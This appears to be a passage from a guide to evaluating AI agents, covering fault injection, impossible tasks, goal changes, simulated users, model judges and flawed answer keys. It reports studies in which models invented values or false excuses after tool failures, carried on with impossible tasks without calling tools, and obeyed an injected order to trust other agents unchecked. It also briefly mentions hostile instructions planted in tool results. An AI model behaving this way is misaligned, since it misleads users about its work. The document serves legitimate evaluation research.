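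To find out whether a failure at the third turn began earlier, the tester can use substitution again and rerun that turn with a prepared history that contains two correct versions. Any rise in the success rate shows how much earlier mistakes had lowered it.

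## Robustness to failed tools, impossible requests and changed goals

If the speech tool times out while the system is making the grandmother's recording, the system could try again, use another tool, or send the Spanish text and explain that there is no recording yet. It could also say it has made the recording when it hasn't. Most benchmarks can't show which of these it would do, because their tools nearly always work.

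Huang and colleagues listed four special cases under robustness in their plan for testing AudioGPT. Annotators write prompts for each case, the system works through a complete session, and other people rate the session on the same 20-to-100 scale used for consistency. But raters who see only the conversation can't always tell whether a result came from a tool. It is safer to define the correct behaviour in advance and compare each difficult run with an easier one.

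| Special case | Input | Correct behaviour | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long chain of tasks | Versions of the dinner request with two, four and eight steps, in one message or over several | Each step uses the right earlier result | Success at each length, compared with the product of the separate steps' success rates |
| Unsupported task | The dinner request with and without a speech tool | Make the recording if the tool exists; otherwise explain what is missing and offer the text | Share of pairs with both versions right |
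| Tool error | The speech tool rejects the file format | Correct the setting, switch tools, or explain the problem and suggest a solution | Success with and without the error, and the share of unsolved errors reported honestly |
| Break in context | After the first recording, the user asks about the weather in Madrid, then says "now make the message shorter" | Answer the question, then shorten the right message | Success on the last request with and without the detour |

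If each of eight steps succeeds 98% of the time when tested on its own, the whole chain should succeed about 85% of the time. A result of 60% would suggest that the system loses track of something between steps.

### Fault injection

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Testers therefore cause them deliberately, a method called fault injection. The basic algorithm has five steps.

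1. Run each task several times with working tools and record the success rate, $S_0$.
2. Choose a call to disturb, a type of fault, the probability $\pi$ that it occurs, and whether it affects one call or every later call to that tool.
3. Run the task again. When the system makes the chosen call, return the fault with probability $\pi$, and otherwise return the tool's real result.
4. Repeat this as often as in step 1. Record the success rate, $S_f$, and which runs contained a fault.
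5. Compare $S_f$ with $S_0$, and calculate the success rate separately for the runs that contained a fault.

Success should be calculated separately for runs with a fault because some runs have none. Suppose each call in a four-step plan fails with probability 0.2. About 59% of runs will contain at least one fault ($1 - 0.8^4$). If overall success falls from 90% to 60%, and runs without a fault still succeed 90% of the time, runs with a fault succeed only about 39% of the time. Automatic retries can also remove faults before they reach the orchestrator, as in the reliability study of 15 models.

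*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 text-based tasks and 270 simulated tools. It runs each task without faults and with four types of fault. The call that will fail is chosen in advance rather than at random. If several tools could do that step, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, so no agent can avoid it by luck.

### Loud and silent faults

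A tool fault can be loud, producing a timeout or an error message, or silent, producing a result that looks normal but is wrong, such as a caption that mentions a birthday cake when the photograph shows a lasagne.

Silent faults test the orchestrator harder because it has to detect the error and identify which result is wrong. Later steps can also make the error harder to notice. Once the system has turned the wrong caption into a fluent Spanish birthday greeting, the recording sounds normal.

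ToolMaze combines this distinction with a second, between temporary faults, which a retry would fix, and permanent faults, which require another tool or a decision to stop. The table shows the share of faults that the agents recovered from, averaged over nine models, when the prompt included a warning that tools might fail.

| | Temporary | Permanent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loud | 81.4% | 38.1% |
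| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on tasks with a silent temporary fault from 6.75% to 43.25%. Without the warning, the model completed 71.25% of undisturbed tasks. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from relying on tools by default rather than from being unable to spot errors. Testers should use the same prompt as in daily use, since a special warning reveals part of the answer.

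Zhu and colleagues also found that recovery improved less with model size than success on undisturbed tasks did. A tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 more points on undisturbed tasks but only 4.9 more points in recovery. The trend is based on only six open-weight models, which differ in more than size.

#### What the user hears after a failure

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model is honest about a failed tool. Each question asks for a value that only one tool can supply, such as an account balance, and that tool always returns something unusable. The scoring distinguishes four replies: an honest report, a refusal with a false excuse, a value with a warning, and a value without one. The last group includes both invented balances and garbled balances from the tool that the model repeats as if they were real.

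Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a false excuse or an unsupported value in 14.1% of 688 cases. It never did so when the tool returned an error status. When the status was "ok", the rate was 45.3% for values replaced by "[REDACTED]", 23.3% for garbled values and 3.5% for results that broke off early. The status did not report these faults, but the model could see that the value was unusable, a clue it would not get from a plausible but wrong caption.

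The researchers then told the model to write a line before each answer saying whether the tool had returned a usable value. This reduced misleading replies from 14.1% to 0.87%. Every tool in the benchmark fails, so testers who want to use this instruction should also try it with working tools.

Even an explicit message from a tool doesn't help every model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents unanswerable questions and a search tool that could report having no answer. For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, this message raised the average share of questions they declined from 24.4% to 83.7%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, it raised the share only from 1.4% to 3.2%, while an instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%.

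#### Whether the system could have noticed

A silent fault is a fair test of the orchestrator only if the orchestrator could have detected it. Suppose a captioning tool wrongly reports a birthday cake in a photograph. A text-only orchestrator that receives only this caption has no reason to doubt it. If the user mentioned lasagne, the orchestrator has a reason to doubt the caption, and if it has a second captioner, it can check. The tester should record what evidence the orchestrator had for each fault. If the orchestrator fails without such evidence, that is a reason to change the system's design, for example by letting the orchestrator see the photograph.

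### Requests that no tool can satisfy

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made solvable tasks impossible by removing the tools they depended on. Three models first attempted tasks from four text-based benchmarks. For each task, the researchers then removed the tools that every successful run had used, which produced 1,036 tasks intended to be impossible. Since a tool used in every successful run isn't always essential, two people checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed that 94.7% of them were impossible.

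Each agent was instructed to judge whether the task was feasible and to stop if a necessary tool was missing, but many carried on.

| Model | Carried on with impossible tasks | Success on the original tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% |

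The smallest Qwen model did nearly as well as the largest on solvable tasks but was much worse at recognising impossible ones. Continuing with an impossible task used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early.

Separating planning from execution helped systems stop when a task was impossible. When Qwen3.5-122B only planned and another model carried out the plan, the pair continued with 2.6% or 4.1% of impossible tasks, depending on the second model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the capabilities it needs before any tool runs, which reveals any that are missing. A tester should also measure how often each pair completes the original tasks, in case the planner rejects too many of them.

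The researchers examined 100 cases in which a model carried on with an impossible task. In 91 of them, the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They describe these answers as correct and suspect that the models had memorised the benchmarks. But for all nine models, the published number of correct answers equals the number of impossible tasks on which the model carried on at all, so the figures can't show how many answers were right.

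A score for stopping also doesn't show whether the system's explanation was honest. If the system has no speech tool, it should say so and offer the Spanish text. Blaming a privacy rule would be a false excuse, and claiming to have made a recording would be a fabrication. Sethi and colleagues' four labels can distinguish these replies if the judge knows which tools the system has. Without that information, their judge mistook truthful statements about a tool's limits for false excuses.

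*AgentAbstain* (2026) guards against excessive refusal with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version and hold back in the other, and the main score is calculated over pairs. In 97 pairs, the reason to hold back appears only after the agent has started using tools, so judging feasibility only at the start would not be enough.

### Faults in systems of several agents

When a system divides work among several agents, such as a planner, a writer and a checker, an agent can receive a bad result from another agent as well as from a tool. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three such systems by altering the agents' prompts, rewriting their outputs, or duplicating and misdirecting their messages. The systems were MetaGPT, which writes code in a fixed sequence of steps; Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and checks its answers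 in a loop; and Camel, which shops online through a dialogue between two agents. Each system ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3.

The main score is the share of originally successful tasks that still succeed with the fault:

$$\text{RS}_f = \frac{\text{tasks completed with fault } f}{\text{tasks completed without faults}}$$

The ranges below cover the two models.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
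| --- | --- | --- |
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Conflicting roles in an agent's prompt | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| An order to trust another agent's output without checking it | 0% | 6–71% |
| Contradictory or vague user instructions | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| Duplicated or misdirected messages | Over 93% | Not tested |

MetaGPT handled the message faults well because ordinary code filters out repeated and irrelevant messages. Its fixed sequence of steps gave it little protection against a bad plan, whereas Table-Critic could send a faulty answer back for correction.

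The instruction to trust without checking produced the widest range in the table. Table-Critic kept 71% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5. GPT-5 followed the harmful instruction and accepted the wrong answers, while DeepSeek-V3 often did not follow it. This is little reason to prefer a model that disobeys instructions. A safer design would put essential checks in code, where a bad prompt can't disable them.

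These results are weaker evidence about which structure is best, because the three systems did different jobs. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* compares structures more directly, using six systems and four kinds of task. Faulty agents reduced performance by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures. The researchers also let the agents challenge one another's outputs and added an inspector agent to review and correct messages, which recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

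MAS-FIRE probably makes the systems it tests look less robust than they are, partly because of how it tests vague instructions. In one example, it changes "Sort by revenue descending" to "Organize the data appropriately". No system could reliably recover the original request without asking, so a test of this fault should include a user who can answer.

Each task also ran only once per condition. A system with an 80% chance of success on every task would repeat only 80% of its successes in a second run, so it would score 80% even without any faults. This matters most for Camel, which completed only 33% to 38% of its tasks even when there were no faults.

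Jia and colleagues also recorded whether a safeguard responded to each fault, whether it fixed the immediate problem, and whether the task then succeeded. For faults in tool calls, safeguards such as automatic retries responded at least 85% of the time and always fixed the call. Yet in the worst case, only about 61% of those tasks succeeded, so a repaired call is not enough to count as a recovery.

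### How errors build up in long chains

If each step of a chain succeeds with probability $p$, and the system recovers from a failed step with probability $r$, the chance that all $n$ steps end well is

$$\left(p + (1-p)\,r\right)^n$$

Each step in the table has an assumed success rate of 95%. The last two columns use recovery rates of 28% and 81%, which are close to ToolMaze's averages for silent and loud temporary faults.

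| Steps | No recovery | 28% recovery | 81% recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 81% | 86% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 69% | 91% |
| 20 | 36% | 48% | 83% |

Better recovery matters more as chains get longer. To raise the 20-step figure from 48% to 83% without improving recovery, a developer would have to make each step succeed 98.7% of the time, which means removing almost three quarters of the tools' errors. It may be easier to make silent faults visible, for example by having code return an error message when a recording is empty.

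The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that recovery leaves no damage behind. In practice, recovering later means repeating more steps. If the system notices the wrong caption immediately, it has to repeat one step, but if it notices only after making the recording, it has to repeat all four. Recovery may also be harder in complicated tasks. In ToolMaze, agents did best on tasks with a simple alternative to the failed tool and worse on tasks with several branches, which needed 11 calls on average. The branching tasks were longer as well as more complex, so the results don't show the effect of length alone.

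### When the user changes the goal

AudioGPT's breaks in context leave the original goal unchanged, but users also change their minds while a system is working. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 165 web tasks, such as comparing routes on a map. A language model rewrote each task as a flawed first request and a later message that restored the original goal, so the correct answer stayed the same and the existing checks still worked.

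The researchers counted the agent's actions in a run without the message, then sent the message in another run after 60% of that number. They compared the interrupted run with one in which the message never came, judging both by the final goal. The success rates below, calculated from the published counts, are for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models.

| Change | Version for the dinner request | Message never came | Message came |
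| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | "Say it's from all of us" | 13% | 55% |
| Revision | "Sorry, it's for Aunt Rosa, not Grandma" | 2% | 54% |
| Retraction | "You don't have to mention the new job" | 30% | 52% |

Mistral Large 3, the weakest model, succeeded in 18% to 22% of the interrupted runs. The 30% figure for retractions suggests that removing some conditions did not change the answer, although the design required every message to affect it.

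The comparison shows that agents use new information, but not how much the change of goal hurts their performance. Measuring that requires a third run in which the agent gets the complete request at the start. If Opus completed 57% of those tasks, the change of goal would have almost no effect on its completion rate. If it completed 80%, the change would lower the rate by about 25 points.

The test with several interruptions has the same problem. Opus's success rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with three, but each message supplied information the task required, so the rise doesn't mean that frequent interruptions are harmless.

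Zou and colleagues also conclude that late changes hurt weaker models more. The evidence is doubtful because three of Claude Haiku 4.5's four rows of results are identical to DeepSeek-V3.1's on every website, which looks like a copying error. Opus did better with later changes, succeeding in 47% of tasks when the change came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came 80% of the way through.

After the user changes a goal, the tester should check the arguments of every later tool call. In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user gave a new starting point. It left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. Similarly, a system could tell the user that the message is now for Aunt Rosa but still address the grandmother in the text it sends to the speech tool.

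None of these changes required the agent to undo its work. As with withdrawn spoken requests, a change is harder to handle when it arrives after an action with lasting effects. If the system has already sent the recording to the grandmother, it should admit this and offer to send a correction. A test should therefore include changes that arrive both before and after the recording goes out.

### Hostile instructions in images and tool results

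An image, document or tool result may contain instructions planted by an attacker. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) classes resistance to such attacks as safety and uses "robustness" only for disturbances not intended as attacks. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the system does what the attacker wanted. Testers should also measure how often the system completes the user's task during an attack, because a system that refused every request would resist every attack without helping the user. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (2025) reports both figures for systems that separate planning from execution. A third measure, the task success rate without an attack, shows whether the defences interfere with ordinary work.

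### How closely artificial faults resemble real ones

Artificial faults are good for comparing systems because every system can face the same fault at the same point, but they are much less reliable for predicting how often a system will fail in daily use. Sethi and colleagues acknowledge that their tools, which always return the same prepared result, don't reproduce the mix of failures in real services. ToolMaze leaves out cascades, in which one tool's error causes others. In MAS-FIRE, GPT-5-mini wrote the false statements and bad plans used as faults, and these may be easier or harder to notice than a real captioner's mistakes.

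Simulated tools can also be unrealistic when they seem to work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical benchmark, MedAgentBench, in which requests to change a patient's record never reach the simulated records system. The benchmark checks only the format of the request and then reports success, so an agent could do well without ever having to handle a failed change.

A tester can make predictions more realistic by using records of real faults. If fault $k$ affects a share $f_k$ of requests and lowers the success rate from $S_0$ to $S_k$, and faults rarely coincide, the expected loss is

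$$\sum_k f_k\,(S_0 - S_k)$$

Suppose timeouts affect 5% of requests and lower the success rate on those requests from 90% to 80%, while wrong captions affect 10% and lower it from 90% to 20%. Timeouts then reduce overall success by half a percentage point, and wrong captions reduce it by seven. A test that injected both equally often would overstate the importance of timeouts relative to wrong captions by a factor of two.

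Silent faults are best tested with the tools' own mistakes. A tester can collect wrong captions from earlier runs and replay them with the photographs that caused them. Unlike random faults, these replays preserve the tendency of tools to fail on the same difficult inputs. A dark photograph may cause errors in both the captioner and its backup, whereas an injected fault usually breaks one and leaves the other working. A system that recovers by asking a second captioner will therefore look more robust in tests with injected faults than it is with real photographs.

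## Human raters, model judges and simulated users as measuring instruments

A test score depends on both the system being tested and the instrument used to measure it. The instrument may be a human rater, a model judge, a simulated user that makes the requests, or an answer key. Each introduces its own errors into the scores.

Suppose a system's true success rate is $p$, and a judge passes a share $a$ of the good results and, by mistake, a share $b$ of the bad ones. The measured success rate is

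$$m = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

If a judge passes 90% of successes ($a = 0.9$) and 20% of failures ($b = 0.2$), a system that succeeds 80% of the time scores 76%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 55%. The judge reduces the gap between them from 30 points to 21. A simulated user changes the true success rate, $p$, by making the conversation easier or harder than one with a real person, and even a perfect judge can't correct that.

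### Simulated users compared with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customers in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task once, producing 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so any systematic difference in the results comes from who or what played the customers.

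Their User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare how customers behave, using counts such as the share of polite messages. If a count is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a score of 48. 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7. The fifth part of the index compares the agent's success rates at five levels of difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings that models and people gave the agent.

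| Part of the index | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) | People compared with other people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Style of writing | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How much information each message gives | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Questions and expressions of doubt | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions when things go wrong | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Whole index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

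The simulated customers were too helpful. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human customer typed fragments such as a name and a postcode, couldn't identify the order, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same role, wrote full sentences, confirmed every detail and finished in three. In another conversation, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The human customer repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking anyway.

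The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models used to simulate users raised its success rate. Four models trained to imitate users lowered it, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following instructions rather than to greater realism. A difference of 14 points is larger than many gaps between competing agents, so a developer could easily credit the agent for a gain that came from using a more cooperative simulator.

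More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Prompting didn't help either. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, show doubt and push back, its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed doubt in 13% of its messages, about twice as often as people did.

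The index is a rough guide because it relies on word matching and gives its six parts equal weight. A simulator can also write quite unlike a person and still produce realistic success rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 61.9 overall, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by 8.6 points on average, close to the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. A tester who needs only a success rate should choose a simulator by its score on the success-rate part of the index. The behavioural parts are needed to study how an agent copes with terse or annoyed customers.

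### A second study with a wider range of people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results with the same simulator varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points, so chance explains some of the nearly nine-point gap but probably not all of it.

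They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. Each person did four tasks. The last column below shows the absolute difference between the agent's success with people and with a GPT-4o simulator, averaged across the six levels.

| Group | Agent's success | Average gap from the simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
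| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulator worked least well as a substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants. The agent also performed worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap widened with age. Among people aged 55 and over, it succeeded in 33.4% of tasks for these speakers, compared with 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English.

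The dialect difference is better supported than the differences between countries. Each country's group had about 40 people, with roughly 27 conversations per level of difficulty. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce an average gap of about seven points with groups of that size. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

### Whether simulators make agents look better or worse

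Both studies found that simulated customers were more polite than people and that agents did somewhat better with them on average. On the 18 tasks in *Lost in Simulation*, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with the simulator and 45.2% with Americans. Zhou and colleagues call simulation an "easy mode", but Seshadri and colleagues found that it made the hardest tasks look too hard. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with the simulator was 60%.

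Some of that pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks into levels by the agent's success in five simulated runs, then compared people's results with those same runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time. It would then be placed at the 0% level, where almost any new set of runs would make the simulator look too pessimistic. The reverse happens at the top level. When the researchers asked the simulator to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed levels, which suggests that the levels weren't stable. Running the original simulator again on the same tasks would show how much of the pattern is real. Until then, the evidence that simulators inflate average success is stronger than the evidence that they understate success on hard tasks.

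People are imperfect measuring instruments too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Real customers also misunderstand things and leave out details, but these participants were paid to pursue somebody else's order. Someone who actually wanted a new keyboard would be less likely to forget to ask for it. So the success rates with people, though more realistic than the simulated ones, may still be too low.

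### Checking a model judge against people

To check a model judge, a tester draws a random sample of results from strong and weak systems. Two people label each result without seeing the judge's label, and the judge labels it by the same rules. The tester then compares the judge's labels with the people's, and the two people's labels with each other.

The share of matching verdicts can be misleading. If 95% of results are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the measure used to check the judge in ToolTurns, corrects for this:

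$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says "pass".

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to reject participants who had been careless in playing their role or answering the survey, and one author labelled 51 conversations to check GPT-5's judgements.

| | Author: pass | Author: fail | Total |
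| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5: pass | 34 | 2 | 36 |
| GPT-5: fail | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 11 | 51 |

They agreed on 43 of the 51 conversations, so $p_o$ is 0.843. By chance, both would say "pass" with probability (36/51) × (40/51) = 0.554 and both would say "fail" with probability (15/51) × (11/51) = 0.063, so $p_e$ is 0.617. Kappa is therefore (0.843 − 0.617) / (1 − 0.617), or about 0.59, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

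Kappa doesn't show which way the judge errs, so the tester should also report the two error rates. GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 good conversations (15%) and accepted 2 of the 11 bad ones (18%). The second rate is very uncertain, since with 11 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 48%. If GPT-5 tended to reject sincere participants who wrote awkwardly, the people left in the study would look more like simulators than real customers do.

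### Closed questions, open questions and tasks with several steps

*HAVE-Bench*, a benchmark presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, tests models on questions that combine images with speech or other sounds. GPT-4o judges the answers. To check its judgments, two people labeled each of 1,350 answers, collected from three models on 150 items of each type.

| Type of task | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and GPT-4o | Kappa for people and GPT-4o |
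| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 98.5% | 98.1% | 0.95 |
| Open questions | 98.0% | 96.5% | 0.93 |
| Tasks with several steps | 97.3% | 96.8% | 0.93 |

The judge did slightly worse on open questions than on multiple choice, a difference of only about 7 of 450 answers. Many of the open questions have short answers, such as the colour of a hat, and GPT-4o is given the correct answer. In multi-step tasks, it checks one action at a time against a written condition. Judging is harder when the standard is vaguer. In ToolTurns, for example, kappa was 0.68 for task success but 0.53 for dialogue quality.

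Comparing kappas from different tests also requires care because kappa depends on the share of results that pass. With 97% agreement, kappa is 0.94 if half the results pass and 0.68 if 95% do.

### Judging sound and pictures

In HAVE-Bench, the human raters saw the picture and had the audio or its transcript, but GPT-4o read only the question, the answer and the reference answer. Their high agreement therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o can judge sounds or images. The design is sensible because GPT-4o can't misjudge a picture it isn't given, but it works only when someone can write down the correct answer.

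A generated recording or slide usually has no single correct version, so a model judge has to examine the file itself and can make the same perceptual mistakes as the system it is judging. A judge that reads only a transcript of the grandmother's message can check the names and the news, but it will miss a cold tone or a mangled accent. In the image-editing tests described earlier, a vision model agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other, and one vision model rated a picture favourably despite its white streaks.

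One way to test such a judge is to plant known faults in copies of good recordings and slides, such as a swapped name or two overlapping text boxes, and count how many it catches. Running the judge on the undamaged originals shows how often it raises false alarms.

A simulated user's voice is another possible source of error. In HAVE-Bench, scores for questions read by professional speakers and by a synthesiser mostly differed by one to three points, and neither group scored consistently higher, although the two groups contained different questions. Synthetic speech therefore seems acceptable for clearly read questions, but this result doesn't extend to accents, hesitations or background noise.

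### Biases of model judges

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings of an agent with people's ratings. The model rated the agent's resemblance to a human higher than people did, by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. But it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete, so an average of its ratings would mix errors in opposite directions.

A judge's bias does more damage when it favours one system over another than when it raises every system's score equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Model judges often favour longer answers, answers from their own model family, and whichever of two answers they see first. Testers can reduce the effect of order by showing each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the verdict stays the same. They can also choose a judge from a different developer and check whether its errors increase with the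 length of the answer.

Changing the judge can change the score even if the system stays the same. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test on long documents, therefore recommends reporting the judge model and its provider with every score.

### When the answer key is wrong

τ-bench avoids model judges by comparing the final database with an answer key, but its verdicts often differed from those of Zhou and colleagues' participants. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench failed to be successful, and 33% of those it passed to be failures or only partial successes. Either side can be mistaken. A customer may be delighted with a refund that company policy forbids, while the key may reject a perfectly good solution.

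In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked τ-bench's tasks by hand and corrected the answers to 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one, the answer key gave a passenger $150 for a delay, although policy allowed this only if the passenger changed or cancelled the booking. In another, a customer wanted the second-cheapest flight, and the key accepted only one of two suitable flights. The instructions were also too vague in 31 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer would ask to pay with "the credit card" but have two on file.

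Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these faults limited airline scores to about 70%. The limit would have been 52% if all 24 tasks had been impossible to pass, so an agent could evidently pass about nine of them anyway. Some corrections make little difference to the score. For instance, one only removes needless searches, which don't affect the final database.

The researchers tested three models before and after correcting the answers and clarifying the instructions.

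| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after the answers were corrected and the instructions clarified. The original scores were too close to rank the models with only 50 tasks, but the new scores put GPT-5 about 20 points ahead of Qwen3, a large difference that the faults had hidden. We can't tell how much of the change came from correcting the answers, because the clearer instructions will have helped too.

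Removing the faulty tasks has a similar effect. The highest accuracy is 83.1% on Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard, which covers the other 26 tasks, and 58.8% on its *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard, which covers all 50. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents' confidence matched their success better on the clean tasks. An agent that confidently solves a task will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

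Scoring rules can also be too generous. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. When the right response is to refuse a refund, for example, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes.

The maintainers of τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced, released corrected tasks in March 2026 as τ³-bench. Scores on the old and corrected tasks aren't comparable. Both studies of simulated users used the old tasks, which affects their absolute success rates more than their comparisons between people and simulators.

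Error rates in other benchmarks vary widely, so a tester can't assume that a benchmark is sound without checking it. In *SALUS* (2026), reviewers found faults in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a test of database queries, and 47 of these were still faulty after the maintainers' own update. Reviewers of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) corrected 101 of its 580 tasks before release. For *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), people checked 507 of the answers a language model had written and found 97.83% of them correct.

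### Choosing an instrument and checking it

The check should use a random sample. MMLongBench-Doc-V2 looked for errors where one system had answered confidently and scored zero. This finds errors in the answer key quickly, but, as the paper acknowledges, it can't show how common errors are overall. It also misses cases where the system's answer and the key are wrong in the same way. If a random check of $n$ tasks finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, or 3% after 100 tasks.

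Detailed labels need more checking than simple verdicts. When five reviewers checked all 1,000 trajectories in *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark, they changed only 5 safe-or-unsafe verdicts but made 165 corrections to the labels for the cause, type and consequences of failures. This work takes time, as in *EgoIntent* (2026), a test of intent in video, where the human baseline, judge check and annotation audit took about 300 person-hours.

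The minimums below are rules of thumb for a test that has to support a choice between systems.

| Question | Suitable instrument | Least human checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the system make the right change to a file or database? | A program with an answer key | Two people solve every task in a small test, or 100 to 200 random tasks in a large one, and the tester also runs an agent that does nothing |
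| Does a written answer match a reference? | A model judge | Two people label about 150 results of each type, including at least 50 failures |
| Does a recording sound warm, or does a slide look tidy? | People who know the language and the purpose, with a model judge to find obvious faults | Two people rate each result that decides the comparison |
| Which version of a system handles conversations better? | Simulated users based on several models | People repeat some easy and hard tasks from each domain, and the tester checks that the ranking holds |
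| How often will real users succeed? | People from the groups that will use the system, with their own requests | A second person compares a sample of the users' verdicts with the trajectories |

Fifty failures are enough to estimate a false-pass rate of 20% to within about 11 points. The fourth row follows Zhou and colleagues' advice to use simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeat a smaller set of tasks with people. The third and fifth rows also need a trial run of the questionnaire, because rating options can leave raters no way to report a failure, as AudioGPT's may.

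Evaluating the response to a single request may require several of these instruments. For the grandmother's message, a program can confirm that the recording exists and isn't empty, and a model judge can compare its transcript with the facts it should contain. A Spanish speaker, ideally one who knows the family, should judge whether it sounds as if a grandchild made it.
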